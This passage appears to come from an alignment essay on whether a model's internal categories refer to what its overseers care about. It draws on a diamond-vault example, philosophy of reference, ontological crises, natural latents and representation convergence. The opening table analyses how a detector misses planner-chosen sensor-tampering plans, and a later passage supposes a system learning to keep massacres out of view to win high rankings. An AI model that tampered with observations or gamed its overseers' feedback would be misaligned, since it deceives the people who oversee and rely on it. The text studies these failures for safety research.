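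The table changes one assumption at a time. In the second row, a fifth of the honest plans are new in some harmless way, and the detector flags half of those. In the third, the trusted data contained so much tampering that the detector flags tampering plans no more often than honest ones. In the last, the planner's search has raised the share of tampering plans to 30%, as in the earlier example with 18 candidate plans.

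| Situation | Plans flagged | Tampering among flagged plans | Tampering among accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5,085 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| Many harmless new plans | 14,076 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Tampering common in the trusted data | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tampering in 30% of plans | 30,500 | 89% | 4.3% |

Harmless novelty causes good plans to be rejected and wastes the time of anyone who investigates the alarms, but it barely changes the risk from the plans that pass. Contaminated trusted data makes the detector useless, and this is hard to notice from the number of alarms, which only falls from 5,085 to 5,000. When tampering is common, most alarms are real, but about one in 23 accepted plans still ends with a false picture.

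## Are a model's categories about the things its overseers care about?

Even with a perfect tampering detector, the owners of a diamond could be wrong about what is in their vault. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond they inherited for a synthetic one of the same size, cut and clarity. The cameras work, and the predictor correctly represents what is on the pedestal. But if its closest category to "the diamond" is "a carbon crystal of this shape", an honest reporter will say that the diamond is there. That answer is correct for the predictor's category, but the owners wanted to know whether the stone they inherited was still there.

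Testing the reporter on earlier nights would not have revealed the problem, because the model's category and the owners' word referred to the same object until the swap. Philosophers have asked more generally what makes a word, or a state inside a system, about one thing instead of another. According to two well-known arguments, the relations among the parts of a theory can't determine this.

### Newman's objection to knowing only structure

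In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world outside our minds. The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained what structure means with a map of acquaintances. The map has a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. It has the same structure as the group, although a line on paper is nothing like knowing somebody.

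Now suppose all we know about a group is that *some* relation among its members has the structure of a certain map, such as three dots with lines joining the first to the second and the second to the third. If we number any three people, even strangers, the relation that holds only between persons 1 and 2 and between persons 2 and 3 has this structure. The same is true of any three objects, so we learn only that the group has at least three members. Newman concluded that if we knew only the world's structure, we would know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

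Newman argued that the problem remains even if we count only real relations and exclude mere lists of pairs like this one. Suppose four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and the structure requires a relation between the first object and each of the others. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is a real, though trivial, relation that meets this requirement. To exclude it, Russell would have to say which relations are important, and he couldn't do that if he knew nothing about them except which objects they connect.

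*Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) recounts that Russell admitted his mistake in a letter to Newman. Votsis thinks Newman's objection proves less than it seems to. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but somebody who counts two piles of objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the piles. Likewise, a structure that scientists discover by observation is informative, even if set theory guarantees that some relation or other has it. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* adds that knowing a particular structure is far from trivial, but still leaves open which objects occupy which places in it. The owners of the diamond also need to know which objects occupy which places.

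Newman's objection also applies to the search for world models inside networks. If a network's activations differ for every input, some function will convert them into a correct plan of the vault, and another will convert them into a plan of a different building. So the existence of such a function is no evidence that the network has a world model. Researchers have to limit the search to simple functions, as they do with probes that can only compute weighted sums, and test those functions on new inputs.

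### Putnam's exchanged names

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied similar reasoning to language. A simple example is a world that contains only a diamond, a pedestal and a camera. The diamond is valuable, it rests on the pedestal, and the camera faces the diamond. The table gives two interpretations of a small language for describing this world.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
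|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the pedestal |
| "the pedestal" | the pedestal | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is valuable" | applies to the diamond | applies to the pedestal |
| "rests on" | relates the diamond to the pedestal | relates the pedestal to the camera |
| "faces" | relates the camera to the diamond | relates the diamond to the pedestal |

"The diamond rests on the pedestal" is true on both interpretations. On the shifted one, "the diamond" refers to the pedestal, "the pedestal" refers to the camera, and "rests on" relates those two objects. "The camera is valuable" is false on both, because on the shifted one "the camera" refers to the diamond and "is valuable" applies only to the pedestal. Longer sentences, such as "exactly one thing is valuable", also keep their truth values, because the names and predicates are shifted in the same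 way.

The shifted interpretation can still match the ordinary one if the facts change. We can stipulate that, on the shifted interpretation, "rests on" relates the pedestal to the camera exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. If a thief takes the diamond, the sentence becomes false on both interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* describes Putnam's own example, which replaces cats with "cats*" and mats with "mats*". In the actual world, cats* are cherries and mats* are trees, but "a cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the same possible situations as "a cat is on a mat".

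So two speakers could agree about every sentence in every possible situation without referring to the same things. Putnam also concluded that a theory that passes every possible test cannot be false, since some interpretation will always make it true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that Newman had anticipated the argument. Lewis found its conclusion incredible and inferred that something other than the truth of our sentences must help to determine what they refer to. Putnam eventually rejected the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

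Engineers know which of a learned model's inputs come from which camera, so nobody can reinterpret those inputs as readings from the door lock. This is an advantage over a bare theory, but the model's hidden states have no labels. If we swap two of them and adjust the rest of the model to match, its forecasts stay the same.

### What could settle what a state is about?

**Causes.** On a causal theory, a word refers to whatever has the right causal relation to its use. In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) argued influentially that a speaker's state of mind doesn't determine what a term refers to. He imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they refer to that liquid, even if their minds are in the same state as ours.

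Putnam later dismissed causal theories as "just more theory". If we add the sentence "words refer to what causes their use" to our beliefs, a shifted interpretation can give "causes" a new meaning and make that sentence true as well. Lewis replied that causation itself constrains what words refer to, not our sentence about causation. If pedestals don't have the right causal connection to people's use of "diamond", the word doesn't refer to pedestals, however we reinterpret the sentence. Most philosophers seem to think Lewis was right, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several recent defences of Putnam.

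If a causal theory is correct, inspecting a model's parameters can't fully reveal what its states are about. Two identical networks could have states about different things if one had learned from the vault and the other from a film set built to look like it. Overseers would therefore need records of where the training data came from. Even those records might not show which cause a state is about. The diamond reflects light, the lens forms an image and the recorder stores a file, so a state that varied with the diamond throughout training also varied with the image and the file.

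**Triangulation.** Donald Davidson, who held that the simplest beliefs are about their regular causes, faced the same problem of choosing a link in the causal chain. He proposed choosing the link where two people's chains meet. When a child learns the word "table" from a parent, the cause of the child's response might be the table or the pattern of light on the child's eye. But the parent is also responding to something, from a different position, and the two respond to each other. The causal chains leading to their responses meet at the table.

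For a learned model, the second chain would have to come from overseers who observe the diamond by another route. If they label recordings by watching the same video, the two chains meet at the recording, and the training gives no reason to think the model's state is about the diamond rather than its picture. If they open the vault before labeling the recording, the chains meet at whatever is on the pedestal. Even then, some ambiguity would remain, such as whether the state is about the stone or its front surface, because both lie where the chains meet.

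**Natural categories.** Lewis argued that what a word means depends partly on the things it could refer to. He described an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in the sentence he was writing, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to this object, but it is a poor candidate for the meaning of an ordinary word. Other groupings, such as silver things, follow real similarities in nature, and Lewis called these more *eligible*. In his view, the best interpretation of a language balances making its speakers' beliefs true against choosing eligible referents.

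Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis thought the most eligible properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were less eligible the longer their definitions in physical terms would be. The shifted interpretation of the vault ranks low by this standard because its "rests on" relates a pedestal to a camera exactly when a third object is in a certain place.

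Lewis's view would help overseers if training favoured eligible categories. A tendency to find simple solutions might have this effect, but what is simple for a network need not be simple in physics. The overseers' own categories would also have to be eligible enough. "A carbon crystal" is much easier to define in physical terms than "the stone our grandmother left us", which involves people, wills and ownership. A model that kept to the most eligible categories would have the wrong category for a family that cares about their grandmother's stone.

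### When a better model has no place for the goal

Designers might give an agent a goal in terms they understand, and the agent might then learn a better model that doesn't use those terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. In de Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to evaluate the room. Its designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the agent's environment, and the agent might manipulate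 its observations.

He proposed translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, and vice versa. To test a pair of translations, we translate a state from one model into the other, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The best pair brings these predictions, and the predicted observations, as close as possible to those the first model makes directly.

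In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search produced this translation:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
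| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

It also relies on observations, which would cause trouble in the vault. Suppose the old model has two states: "safe", in which the camera always shows a diamond, and "stolen", in which it never does. The new model adds a third, "stolen, with a photograph in front of the lens". De Blanc's measure gives an infinite penalty to any translation that rules out an observation the new model predicts. The third state must therefore translate at least partly as "safe", the only old state in which the camera shows a diamond. The agent would then give a vault with a photograph some of the value of a vault with a diamond.

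John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from people's values instead of an agent's goal. People care about many things they can't observe, so their values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, they want strangers they will never meet to be happy, not just to seem happy. An AI system that learned from people's rankings of pictures of possible worlds might miss this difference. People would give low rankings to pictures with visible mass graves, and the system might learn to prefer worlds where massacres stay out of the news.

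A system can't always aim for the true values of the latent variables people care about, because some of those variables may have no counterpart in its own model. Suppose somebody cares about the happiness of ghosts. If the system uses that person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but its own, better model contains no ghosts to make happy. Watching what the person does won't solve this problem, because people act on their estimates of the things they value. Wentworth thinks "tree" is a more hopeful case. Trees share a pattern that occurs all over the world, and examining one tells us about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

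Ontology mismatch creates the same difficulty for the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted to train, even if the predictor tracks every atom in the vault. Suppose a thief replaces one atom of the diamond each night with another of the same kind. The facts about the atoms don't determine on which night the stone stops being the one the owners inherited. No answer could be right until the owners decided what they care about. Friedl and colleagues' theorems assume that this problem does not arise.

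### When must two models share a concept?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved that some latent variables must be translatable between any two models that meet certain conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the data, such as readings from two instruments. The owners and the predictor give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may explain the data with different latent variables. Call the owners' variable T and the predictor's M. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

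- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The latent variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Both T and M must satisfy this condition.
- **Redundancy.** Either part of the data is enough on its own to determine the latent variable. Only T must satisfy this condition.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies them. We can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

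If T is a natural latent, the predictor's M always determines it. A simple argument shows why:

1. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Suppose we learn the value of M. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent of each other, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But these two quantities are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
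4. So once we know M, T can have only one value.

No condition on T weaker than redundancy would guarantee that every possible M determines T. The predictor might use X₁ as its latent variable, since mediation then holds trivially. M would then determine T only if X₁ alone does. The same is true of X₂, so T has to be redundant.

The theorem also works if the conditions hold only approximately. If T satisfies redundancy to within ε bits and mediation is exact, then M leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about T. In the earlier example, the cameras fail independently, and each still shows the diamond 10% of the time when it is missing. One camera then leaves an average of about 0.24 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. With two cameras, the theorem therefore guarantees only that M leaves at most 0.48 bits, compared with 1 bit for total ignorance. If each of the two parts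 of the data is instead a group of three cameras, the limit falls to about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping data this way.

The guarantee disappears if one recorder stores all the images and somebody has tampered with it. Suppose the cameras are otherwise perfect, so their pictures always agree. The natural latent for these pictures is whether they *show* a diamond, not whether the diamond is *there*, because neither picture determines whether it is there. The predictor must have a variable that determines what the pictures show, but it need not have one for the diamond. A guarantee about the diamond would require two parts of the data that each reveal it and that no single act of tampering can affect.

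Many sets of data have no exact natural latent. The heights of two sisters are related, but neither height tells us exactly what the two have in common. The theorem also requires the owners and the predictor to agree about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, but people use a powerful predictor partly because its forecasts are better than their own. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. The translation might be too complicated for anyone to find, which was also the problem with penalising a reporter's complexity.

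### Do separately trained models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell suspect that many different systems will use natural latents when they exist. A natural latent is the minimum information a system needs from one part of the data to predict the other part as well as possible, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from representing it.

Most of the evidence on convergence concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reasoning is that pictures and texts are both projections of the same world, so a model trained on pictures and one trained on texts should end up with similar structures. That paper treats human brain activity as a third projection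 and tests whether the factors thought to make models converge, such as size and competence, also make them more similar to brains.

In a common test, researchers give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the ten match. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

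Part of this growth could be an illusion. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, while two with 24 layers offer 576, so larger models have more opportunities to match by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects by measuring how similar the representations look when the items are shuffled. According to a summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the tendency for larger models to be more similar largely disappeared on measures that compare whole representations, but remained on measures that compare neighbours. Models increasingly agreed on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

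For example, suppose one model places a cat, a dog and a lorry at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. In both models, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and the lorry's nearest neighbour is the dog. But the distance between the dog and the lorry, which represents how different they are, is 2 in the first model and 99 in the second.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) have since shown that the correction can remove the trend because of how it treats the best match among many layers, so models may still be converging on more than neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even between models and the human brain, but finds no agreement about what the representations are converging towards. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World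 Models* (2026) notes that convergence remains largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, like the one in the vault.

Convergence would make translation easier, since a method that worked on one model might work on the next. But convergence doesn't show that the shared categories are about what people think they are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations without an account of what determines their content, and suggests looking at how models use their representations in tasks. The comparisons have more content than Newman's pure structure, because researchers know which caption belongs to which photograph. However, this knowledge connects the representations to the photographs, and only indirectly to what the photographs show.

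Models trained on similar data can also converge on the same mistake. Even if they make no mistakes, they may learn the distinctions that help them predict and neglect others that matter to people. If the synthetic diamond looks the same as the original on camera, telling them apart doesn't improve predictions of the images. Every model trained on those images could learn the same category, "diamond on the pedestal", and apply it to both stones.
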